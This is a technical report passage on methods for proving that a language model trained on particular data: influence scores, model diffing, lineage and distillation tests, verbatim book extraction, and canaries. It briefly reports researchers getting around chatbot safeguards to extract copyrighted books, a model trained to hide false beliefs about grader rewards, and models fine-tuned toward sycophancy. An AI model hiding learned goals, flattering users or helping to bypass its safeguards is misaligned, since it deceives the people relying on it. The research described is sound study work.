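The case report ranks highest, although the developer never used it, because the calculation doesn't depend on the second column. Anyone with the weights can compute a gradient for any text, and a text on the same subject as the output will often have a similar gradient. The score estimates what a training document contributed, or what an unused document would have contributed if it had been in the training data. If the publisher supplied only case reports, 40,000 of them, a case report would always rank first.

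Training on a document can lower its influence score. As the model gets better at predicting the document, the document's gradient tends to shrink, which lowers the score. An unused report that the model predicts poorly may therefore outrank one it learned well. The publisher could check whether the disputed reports score differently from comparable reports it knows the company didn't use, but this would amount to a membership test based on gradients.

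Eichin and colleagues' study shows that an influence score can be calculated without real exposure to the text. To estimate how memorised passages would have affected Pythia at different points in its training, they inserted the passages into a batch of other text and calculated the update that this batch would have caused at each saved checkpoint. They didn't look up when the model had actually seen the passages. The method is legitimate for studying memorisation because they already knew that the passages were in the training data.

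They also measured how closely each passage's own update pointed in the direction that would lower its loss, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. Memorised passages scored about 0.3 to 0.4 if they occurred more than five times in the training data, and about 0.25 if they occurred five times or fewer. Passages that the model couldn't recite scored about 0.18. All of these passages were in the training data, so the experiment compares memorised with unmemorised training text. It doesn't show how text that wasn't used in training would have scored.

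A developer with complete records could do much better with Eichin and colleagues' method, which can divide the change in loss at a real training step exactly into the contributions of each text in the batch, the momentum left over from earlier steps, and a routine shrinking of the weights. This could show how much a case report affected a diagnosis at each step where the model trained on it. But the developer would have to know which texts were in each batch, and so would already need to know that the model trained on the report, which is what the publisher is trying to prove.

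### Tracing an output through a known corpus

Anyone can directly search the training data of an open model such as Olmo. OLMoTrace, a tool that Barez and colleagues also cover, finds the longest runs of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. If the search finds a case report, that report was in the training data. There is no need to estimate a false positive rate, provided the published data is complete.

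Finding a training document that shares a phrase with the model's output can't show that the model learned the passage from that document. A phrase like "presented with a three-day history of fever" probably occurs in thousands of medical texts, and the model could have produced it if any one of them had been missing. A phrase search also misses documents that taught the model the same facts in other words. If the candidates are all real training documents, influence scores can help with both problems by ranking them by estimated effect, even if none shares a phrase with the output.

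For a closed model, an outsider might search a public collection of web pages instead. If a distinctive sentence from the model's output appears there, the sentence was on the web. The outsider would still need the developer's own data to tell whether the developer trained on that page, another copy or neither.

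## What does comparing two models reveal about the data that separates them?

If a developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow subject, comparing the model before and after can reveal that subject to someone who has seen none of the data. This result, from a method called model diffing, is the closest interpretability has come to reading training data out of a model. The two versions share their earlier training, so any difference between them comes from the later data and how the developer trained on it.

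Suppose a hospital software firm downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on medical text. A publisher suspects that the text came from its database, and a court orders the firm to hand over the fine-tuned weights. The publisher can download the original model, so it has both versions.

### Reading the difference in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, present a method called the Activation Difference Lens:

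1. Take 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. Run each passage through both models and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
3. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all the passages.
4. Translate each average difference into tokens. One way is to feed it straight into the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores. Another is to insert it into the model while the model processes a prompt that simply repeats words, and see which word comes next.
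5. Steer the fine-tuned model, which means adding a multiple of the average difference to its activations while it answers everyday prompts, and read what it writes.

Suppose the activations are two numbers. On one passage the fine-tuned model has (2.1, 0.4) and the original has (1.0, 0.5), a difference of (1.1, −0.1). On another passage the difference is (0.9, 0.1). The average difference is (1.0, 0.0). Both models were given the same passages, so subtracting mostly cancels out the passages' content and leaves a shift that fine-tuning added to the activations on every input.

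In one case, the researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents about baking cakes. The average difference translated into tokens such as "Culinary" and "masterful". When they steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about a method for baking cakes.

They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six to hide a secret word in a game, and one to express a preference for cats. An agent built on GPT-5 received the tokens and the steered answers, and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It then described what the fine-tuning was for, and another language model, given the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5.

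The agent identified the broad objective (a grade of at least 2) for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent without access to the internals, even though that agent could send 50 prompts. They identified specific details (a grade of at least 4) for 30% and 1% of the models, respectively. The publisher also wouldn't need to know exactly which version of the open model the firm started from. On the models with false facts, the agent did about as well when the comparison model hadn't yet had chat training.

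Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To check this, they replaced the shifted part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents, as expected, but better on ordinary text for two of the three models tested.

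### How broader training hides the trace

The explanation also implies that more varied training data could remove the trace. When the researchers added 4,000 ordinary web pages to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, the trace weakened substantially. With 40,000 pages added, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The method therefore works best on models like the 33 in the study, and the researchers warn against treating such models as realistic examples of fine-tuning.

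If the firm had fine-tuned only on the 40,000 case reports, the method might well reveal that the model had trained on clinical cases. Adding an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data could hide this. In a mid-training stage like Olmo 3's, the reports would be mixed with about 1,700 times as much other text.

Comparing the models' predictions instead of their activations gives better results. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on about 1,000 ordinary passages. At each of the first 30 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose raw scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio tested, up to two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document, and the agent wrote better descriptions with it. The failure at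 1:1 is therefore a limit of the Activation Difference Lens, though nobody has shown that any method works at 1:1,700.

Kocher and colleagues' method needs the scores for every token in the vocabulary, which commercial services rarely provide, but not the weights. They tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward, such as chocolate in recipes, and then trained to hide them. At least a third of the beliefs had a related token among the most frequent ones. However, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate" are hard to explain without the beliefs, but "math" and "Tech" could appear for many reasons.

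Other researchers have translated the difference in other ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) estimates the effect the difference would have on the model's final layer, then translates that effect into tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the difference in sentences, using the tool from the previous section. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the models that played the guessing game. They did worse than the Activation Difference Lens on models trained on bad advice, possibly because they described the format of the training text more than its subject.

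### From a subject to a source

Even a correct description of what a model learned can be wrong about its training data. The model with a preference for cats had been trained only on lists of numbers. Researchers use the term subliminal learning for cases like this, where a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. The Activation Difference Lens produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent concluded that the fine-tuning had used "cat- and pet-centered content". The agent received the top grade of 5 because it had correctly identified the preference, even though its conclusion about the training data was false.

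The 91% also comes without a false positive rate. All 33 models had gone through narrow fine-tuning, so the agent never examined a model without it. The publisher could supply the missing comparison by fine-tuning its own copy of the open model on case reports from free journals. If that control model produces the same tokens as the firm's model, such as "syndrome" and "biopsy", the result shows only that the firm used clinical text. The steered answers wouldn't settle whose text it was, because Minder and colleagues found only that such answers resembled the fine-tuning documents in meaning and format, not that they reproduced their sentences.

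Quirks of formatting could give the publisher stronger evidence. Kocher and colleagues examined a model fine-tuned on invented documents about cakes and computer code. One group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the documents' headings. Another contained "guard", apparently because the documents mentioned made-up names such as CodeGuard and TechGuard. If fragments of an unusual heading in the publisher's reports appear for the firm's model but not for the control, that would be good evidence for a source claim, though not for a file claim.

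### From a change in weights to substitute documents

An investigator could look for documents that would have changed the model in the same way as its training data, rather than try to describe that data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this using the weights of the original and fine-tuned models and a large collection of public text. Training on any document would move the original weights in some direction. The method searches for a set of documents that together would move the weights in the direction they actually moved.

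The method has to choose the documents as a set because the best individual matches tend to resemble one another. Suppose fine-tuning changed a model's two weights by (3, 3), and three documents would push them by (2.2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Taking the dot product of each push with the actual change gives scores of 6.6, 6 and 6. The first two documents together push by (4.2, 0), which leaves the second weight unchanged. The first and third together push by (2.2, 2), which is almost exactly the right direction. The method therefore picks one document at a time, taking into account those already picked. To save computation, it uses only the gradients of the model's last layer.

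In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, to sort news stories into four categories. They then selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages, let the fine-tuned model assign a category to each, and trained a new copy of GPT-2 on the result. They did the same for encyclopedia entries in 14 categories and for positive and negative film reviews. The table gives the new copies' accuracy, in percent:

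| Task | 1,000 random passages | 1,000 selected passages | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 65.6 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 40.2 | 59.9 | 88.0 |
| Film reviews | 55.2 | 63.8 | 80.9 |

The selected passages closed almost two thirds of the gap between random passages and the true data for news, but only a third for film reviews. On news, choosing the best individual matches instead gave 48.0%, worse than choosing at random.

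This is an impressive way to find useful substitutes, but it doesn't prove membership, because none of the 1,000 selected passages came from the true training data. They were also only slightly more similar to the true data than random passages were. On a measure of how far apart two collections are in meaning, the distance for news was 1.07 with the selected passages and 1.11 with random ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on web documents and measured its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Perplexity was 3.3 after training on random passages, 2.3 on selected ones and 2.0 on the true data, while the distance in meaning barely changed. For a smaller Llama, choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity worked about as well as matching gradients (2.63 against 2.61).

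As with influence scores, a document can match well even if the developer never used it. If the publisher added its case reports to the collection, the method might select hundreds of them just because training on them would have roughly the same effect as training on the developer's real data.

### Asking one model to read another's weights

Chatbots can now examine model weights. In 2026, Takehi and others at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked what each network had learned to do. Three of the networks were tiny language models that predict one character at a time, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. The researchers removed the parts that connect the weights to particular characters. Astra named the right language in both of its attempts on each model.

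In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 on three new models of similar design, each with about 7 million weights left after the removal. Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run the models. Kundu asked it to name the training language without giving it a list of candidates. He ran five attempts per model and graded them by rules written in advance.

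Claude answered "English" all 15 times, with a stated confidence of 0.3 to 0.4. Five of the answers were correct, but they don't show that Claude inferred anything about the language from the weights. If Kundu had tested only the English model, Claude would have scored five out of five.

The weights did contain a clue. Claude estimated that the Python model used about 75 to 100 distinct characters and the others 26 to 38. The higher figure fits computer code, which uses many symbols, but Claude then argued that it didn't look like code. Claude was much better at analysing how the models worked. In all 15 runs, it found the component that measurements had shown to be responsible for continuing repeated patterns. In other experiments, it recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when Kundu asked what small image generators drew, Claude answered handwritten digits in 11 of 21 runs,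 although the training images showed circles, squares and triangles. Handwritten digits are a standard choice for training small image models, and Kundu concludes that Claude falls back on such common answers when asked about training data.

Always giving the same answer can't explain Astra's result, because three different answers were correct. Astra may be better at this than Claude, or its networks may have been easier to interpret. Either way, telling Python from English is much easier than telling one medical database from another.

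Claude did well when it had two models to compare and knew what difference to look for. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Google's small Gemma models on the same questions, training one model in each pair to answer correctly and the other to agree with whatever the user suggested. Claude examined the weights of each pair twice and picked the agreeable model every time. Both attempts on a pair relied on the same component, so the six successes amount to three independent ones, which guessing would produce one time in eight. The publisher could similarly ask which of two models had trained on its reports, but it would first need a pair that differed only in that respect.

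### Whether one model descends from another

A fine-tuned model inherits the effects of its original model's training. If the publisher can prove that a large developer trained on its reports, and that the hospital firm built its product from that developer's model, then the reports also influenced the firm's weights, even if the firm never had a copy of the reports.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that an investigator can run with the weights of both models. The null hypothesis is that the two developers started from separately drawn random weights. The main test gives an exact p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a similarity at least as great as the one observed. This p-value is valid regardless of what either model trained on. A second test gives no exact p-value, but it still works if someone has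 disguised the weights or changed the model's architecture. It could identify which parts Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

If the suspect model is available only through a chat service, its developer's competitor can use the order of its own training data instead. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, named their test after palimpsests, parchments on which traces of older writing remain under the new. Language models remember recent training data better than older data, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning. The test has three steps:

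1. Take a random sample of texts from the first model's training data, along with a record of when each text came up in training.
2. Compute how probable the suspect model finds each text. Subtract the same figure for an unrelated reference model, to correct for texts that are easy to predict.
3. Compute the rank correlation between these differences and the texts' positions in training.

test statistic = rank correlation of [log p(text) in the suspect − log p(text) in the reference] with the text's position

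Because developers shuffle their data, every order of the texts was equally likely. If the suspect model has no connection to the first model, its behavior should be unrelated to the actual order. With four texts there are 24 possible orders, so a perfect match has a p-value of 1/24, or about 4%. With 100,000 texts, even a correlation of 0.02 has a p-value below one in a billion. Most of the measured correlations were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1.

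The reasoning is the same as in Zhang and colleagues' rank test, except that the shuffling provides the random draw. The test stays valid even if the suspect model trained on exactly the same texts in a different order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got a p-value of at most one in 100 million in all but six cases. The three versions with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting the original training data, so hiding these models' origin had considerably reduced their quality. The test can also work without token probabilities. In one experiment, the researchers had OLMo continue each of 3 million openings once and still got a p-value of 0.00016.

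They also found a probable mistake in Pythia's documentation. One model was labelled as trained on a version of The Pile without duplicates, but its predictions showed no correlation with the order of that data (p = 0.91). They did correlate with the order of the version with duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). A model's behaviour can thus contradict the official record of its training data, if someone has the order of both candidate datasets.

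The publisher has never trained a model, so it has no such order and would need help from the developer of the first model. That developer may not want to reveal its data for fear of copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only the order of harmless material, such as Wikipedia pages. That would be enough to show that the firm's model descends from the developer's, but the publisher would still have to prove that the developer's training data included the case reports.

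### Similar answers from unrelated models

Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that a simpler method, comparing two models' answers to the same prompts, can go badly wrong. They tried a published test of this kind, by Nikolic and others, on a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. The model scored 0.77 for similarity to a fine-tuned version of itself. It scored higher, 0.80, against a separately trained Pythia model, because the two had trained on nearly the same data. The test would have classified this unrelated pair as related, with a p-value of about one in 100,000.

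A developer could therefore be accused of copying a rival's model when both had only downloaded the same public collection. The publisher also can't treat the similarity as evidence that both models trained on the case reports, because training on The Pile can make their answers similar whether or not either model trained on the reports.

### When only the outputs were copied

A company can also copy from a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model on them. Several companies have publicly complained that competitors do this with their models.

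The lineage tests are of little use here. The student starts from its own weights, so a weight-based test should find the two models independent. Any trace of the teacher's training order would have to reach the student through the teacher's answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues did find such traces in generated text, but they needed several hundred thousand tokens when they didn't retrain any models, even with text that came directly from the model being tested.

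Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look at how the student's predictions changed. They need an earlier version of the student, or a close relative, as a reference. They collect each possible teacher's answers to a set of prompts and compute:

score of a teacher = average of (reference's loss on its answers − student's loss on its answers)

Suppose the student has a loss of 0.9 on teacher A's answers and 0.7 on teacher B's. The loss on B's answers may be lower just because they are easier to predict. If the reference has losses of 1.3 and 0.8, the scores are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, which suggests that A is the better match.

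The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers trained themselves. Using the student's loss without a reference picked the right teacher for only two. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models known to have trained on its answers.

These results depended on having the teacher's full reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the method was wrong for all seven models. This is a serious problem because many commercial models show users at most a summary of their reasoning. Unusual instructions to the teacher also caused errors. When the researchers distilled four students using a special prompt format that the method didn't account for, it identified the teacher of only two.

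Picking the best match also assumes that one of the candidates is the teacher. To decide whether any distillation took place, Rawat and colleagues require the top candidate to lead the runner-up by a minimum margin. To test for false positives, they removed the true teacher from the list. The method produced none when they had set the margin using other students of the same teachers, but five in 19 cases when they had set it using students of different teachers. Someone investigating suspected distillation usually can't know which situation applies.

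The researchers also tried the method on models whose origins are in dispute. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they used a preview version from November 2024 as the reference. The closest match was DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, two months before QwQ-32B, so QwQ-32B could have learned from it. The researchers call such findings preliminary. Developers may use several teachers, and the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

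Two other methods need less access. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) uses only text from the student and the possible teachers. Some of the models it examined were students of DeepSeek-R1 that other groups had trained further, and it identified the documented teacher of every one. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) learns how each family of models typically writes. It attributed two students of OpenAI's GPT to the GPT family, although one was built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other on Meta's Llama. For a commercial model with no known teacher, this method shows only which family the model's writing most resembles. The web contains a lot of ChatGPT's text, so a model could acquire some of that style even if its developer never queried GPT.

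Distillation makes the publisher's case harder to prove. Suppose a large developer trained a model on the case reports, and the hospital firm then trained its own model on that model's answers about rare diseases. The firm's model might use the publisher's severity scale and reach its editors' conclusions even though the firm never trained it on the reports. Proof of the distillation would support a source claim against the firm, but it would support a dataset claim only if the developer's model had reproduced some of the reports' text in its answers.

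## When does reproducing a text prove that the model was trained on it?

If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage word for word, and the prompt did not reveal it, the model almost certainly trained on that wording. No other trace in a finished model is as convincing, unless the owner marked the text before publishing it. But the model may have learned the wording from any copy or quotation, and most training text never comes out this way.

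### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Lawyers and researchers use "memorise" in several senses, which Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish. Memorisation means that someone could reconstruct a substantial piece of training text almost exactly from the model, by any means. Extraction means that a user deliberately gets the model to output such a copy. Regurgitation means that the model outputs one, whatever the user intended.

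A chatbot that answers a physician's question about a rare disease with three paragraphs of a publisher's commentary is regurgitating the text. If the publisher's expert witness gets the same paragraphs on purpose, this is also extraction. In both cases, the model memorised the text during training, though courts have not settled whether this makes the model's weights a copy of it.

All three terms assume that the text was in the training data, which is what the publisher has to prove. Liu and colleagues therefore use a more neutral word, "completion", for what an outsider can observe, which is that the model receives the beginning of a text and produces the rest.

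### The probability of a passage

An investigator with access to token probabilities can calculate how likely a completion is without waiting for the model to write it. She gives the model the text that comes before the passage, then multiplies the probabilities of the passage's n tokens:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n) = e^(−n × loss)

Researchers call this probabilistic extraction. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so it should appear about once in 200 attempts. At 0.5 per token, it would appear about once in a million billion attempts. The publisher's case report had a loss of 1.2 per token. A 50-token passage with that loss has a probability of e^(−60), or about 10⁻²⁶.

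By these standards, 0.5% is very high. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

### Length, predictability and the prompt

A chatbot can repeat any text that a user pastes in, so the prompt matters as much as the output. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could sue a toothpick company too. In the joke, which Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, measuring a toothpick in the right units and translating the number into English produces the day's lead article. The instructions for reading the toothpick would have to contain the article. An article's first line doesn't contain the rest, so a model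 that reproduces the whole article when given only that line didn't copy the rest from the prompt.

A prompt can also supply a passage in less obvious ways. Some researchers counted a quotation as memorised if a computer search could find a prompt that was shorter than the quotation and made the model produce it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* repeated this test on Llama 2 13B and found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

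Zhang and colleagues explain why short prompts and long passages make better evidence by extending their rank test. Imagine a list of every plausible continuation of the investigator's prompts. A success means that the disputed text came first on that list for at least one prompt. If all the continuations were equally likely beforehand, then roughly:

false positive rate ≤ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

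With 1,000 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, the chance that a model reproduces the passage without having been trained on it is at most one in a million. Trying more prompts raises that chance, but it falls very quickly as the passage gets longer. Even with only two reasonable choices for each token, 50 tokens would allow about a million billion continuations. But "1 2 3 4" has essentially only one plausible continuation, so a model could produce it without having seen that particular text.

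Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that treating all plausible continuations as equally likely is a simplification, and nobody can count those continuations. A long passage can also be predictable. If the publisher's reports all end with a standard patient consent statement, the model could have learned to recite it from other journals that use the same one.

### How often unseen text comes out

Researchers can measure how often a model reproduces text by coincidence, instead of estimating it, by running the same procedure on text that the model cannot have seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* did this with OLMo 2 32B and Wikipedia. The researchers took 5,000 passages from entries dated between 2021 and the end of 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were not. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it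 continued the passage word for word.

The model reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be coincidence. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. These figures give likelihood ratios of about 4 for a ten-token match and 18 for a 50-token match. The 50-token ratio is probably too low, because the only "unseen" passage that the model completed at that length was actually in the training data. The two groups also differ in date, so the newer entries may have been slightly harder to predict.

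*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a study that fine-tuned models to expand summaries into prose, then measured how much of the output matched published books. The study did not repeat the measurement on books the models had never seen, so nobody can tell how much of the overlap was coincidental. It did include a different control and described the result as near zero, a description the critique disputes.

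### Books in open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights. Starting at every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would generate the next 50. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books used to train Meta's Llama models and Pythia.

The table shows how much of two novels lies in passages with a probability of at least 1%. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

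| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on both books. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter*. Given only the first few words of chapter one and the chapter headings, it reproduced nearly the whole book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. But it had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the 200 books. Popularity seems to explain part of the difference, since people quote popular books all over the web.

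As one control, the researchers tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete text in only four small parts of the book, which contained famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. As a second control, they tested Llama models on books published in 2025. In one of these books, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable of about 62,000 passages had a probability about ten trillion times lower than the 0.1% threshold.

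That gap suggests that the threshold is stricter than necessary. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* instead set the threshold using a comparable book. For each of four books in Llama's training data, the researchers chose a newer book by the same author. They removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the newest *Hunger Games* novel, and found the most probable 50-token passage that remained. A passage in the older book counted as memorised only if it was more probable than that passage.

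For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorised 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but essentially nothing of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold is the maximum from a single book, so it has no known false positive rate. The publisher's passage has a probability of 10⁻²⁶, which unseen prose can also reach, so it would be weak evidence of training at best.

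### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots usually hide their token probabilities, and their developers train them not to recite copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books from four of them. They supplied only a short piece of each book's opening and counted only in-order passages with at least 100 matching words, allowing small gaps. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

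| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest matching passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. They used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so the table can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. Even GPT-4.1's 4% amounts to about 3,200 words, far too many to match by coincidence.

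Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. For *A Game of Thrones*, none of GPT-4.1's output counted as reproduced text. It wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events in different words, as a model trained on summaries and fan discussions might. Such output is evidence that the training data described the story, but not that it included the novel's text.

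As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested the four models on a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all their training cutoffs. None of the models could continue even its opening. One control book can't establish an error rate, but the evidence from the long matches hardly depends on this control. A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, co-wrote this study, the one on open models and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, so the three studies' agreement is less independent than it may look.

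### Completing text that was not in the training data

The main evidence against treating reproduction as proof of training is a retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues. They removed every exact copy of the test sequences from the training data, and the retrained models still completed about 40% of them. That share was fairly stable across models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights. For the model with 1.6 billion weights, they had removed about 150,000 sequences, and it still completed tens of thousands of them.

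To find out why, the researchers searched the original training data for text similar to a random selection of the surviving sequences. They found near-duplicates of every one. Many of the surviving sequences were meaningful text, such as famous quotations. The strictest filter removed any stretch of data that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, and the few sequences that survived it were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case where the model seemed to have produced the same prose independently.

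In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models could not have seen, including part of a news article. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text, such as by replacing random tokens or changing the case of letters, and fine-tuned models on them. Many of the models could then recite the original almost perfectly, although no long run of it had appeared in the fine-tuning data. A developer who defines presence in the data by exact matches could therefore truthfully report that a text was absent, even though the model could recite it.

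Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the finding in *Train Once, Answer All* as one of ten experiments in a single training run. Their model, a version of OLMo 2 with about 1.5 billion weights, completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although they did not appear word for word in its training data.

Neither percentage is a false positive rate for ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues started with sequences that a model had already memorised, and tested completions of only 25 tokens. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* counts near-duplicates as training data, which resolves most of the disagreement. If the company's model recites a case report because it trained on a copy with different punctuation, the publisher is right that the model trained on that wording, though not on the exact token sequence.

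### What a long extract establishes

Suppose the company's model, given only a report's title, writes out 300 words of the editors' commentary with a few trivial changes. The publisher can then say with confidence that the model was trained on that wording or something very close to it. This doesn't show that the model was trained on the whole report, let alone the whole database. Ahmed and colleagues limit their claims to the passages they recovered, except for the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely.

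The publisher would also have to check where else the passage appears. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that appear all over the web, so a model could have learned them without training on the novel. The commentary is better evidence than a report's free first paragraph, but a subscriber may have posted the commentary on a forum.

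Even if the model reproduced the whole report, the extract wouldn't identify which copy it was trained on. For example, the Books3 version of *Harry Potter* uses British spellings such as "Mum". An extract with "Mom" would hint at an American edition, but one with "Mum" could come from either a purchased British copy or a pirated one. An extract also can't show that the company downloaded anything from the publisher's website or broke a licence, because that depends on who obtained the text, how, and what terms they had accepted.

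### When nothing comes out

The publisher's failure to extract any reports does not prove that the company never used them, though the company may argue that it does. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that training on a text is necessary for extracting it but not sufficient. For example, Llama 3.1 70B was certainly trained on *Sandman Slim* but can reproduce almost none of it.

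An investigator's method may also fail to extract text that a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B could complete about 12.5% of *Beloved* when given 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% when given 800. Many studies check only the continuation produced by always picking the most probable next token. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that this misses a great deal of text that probability calculations reveal.

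Some memorised passages are too improbable to appear in practice. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but would produce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. At the highest of the four thresholds, a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

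A commercial model may also fail to reproduce a text it has memorised because of its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of *Harry Potter*'s first chapter, but produced more memorised text when started from later chapters. Ahmed and colleagues also tried to extract *The Duchess War*, a novel from Books3, and failed with all four models, as they had with the novel from 2025. These failures don't show whether the developers trained on *The Duchess War*.

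The publisher's failure would prove little. As a rough calculation, if the model could complete 0.6% of the passages it trained on, as Llama 3.1 70B could for Books3, it would fail on any one of them 99.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then about 0.994, which lowers a 10% probability that the company used the passage to 9.95%.

Failing to extract any of a thousand passages doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on them, because memorisation is concentrated in a few works. If the model had been trained on them and each had the same 0.6% chance of coming out, the chance of a thousand failures would be only about 0.2% (0.994¹⁰⁰⁰). But if nobody had quoted the case reports, the company could have trained on all 40,000 and the publisher might still be unable to extract a single one.

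## Can data owners prepare their data so that its use can be proved later?

Data owners can make the use of their data provable later if they add a randomly chosen string to it before release and keep a record of the draw. A model that never trained on the chosen string should have a similar loss on it to its loss on the strings that were not chosen. A case report offers no such comparison, because nobody can say what loss a model would have had on it without training on it.

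### A canary test, step by step

Suppose the publisher wants to find out later whether anyone has trained on its new reports. It can use a canary, a random string planted in the data:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of equal length.
2. Draw one of them by lot. This is the canary.
3. Deposit the list and the result of the draw with a notary, then publish the canary with every new report.
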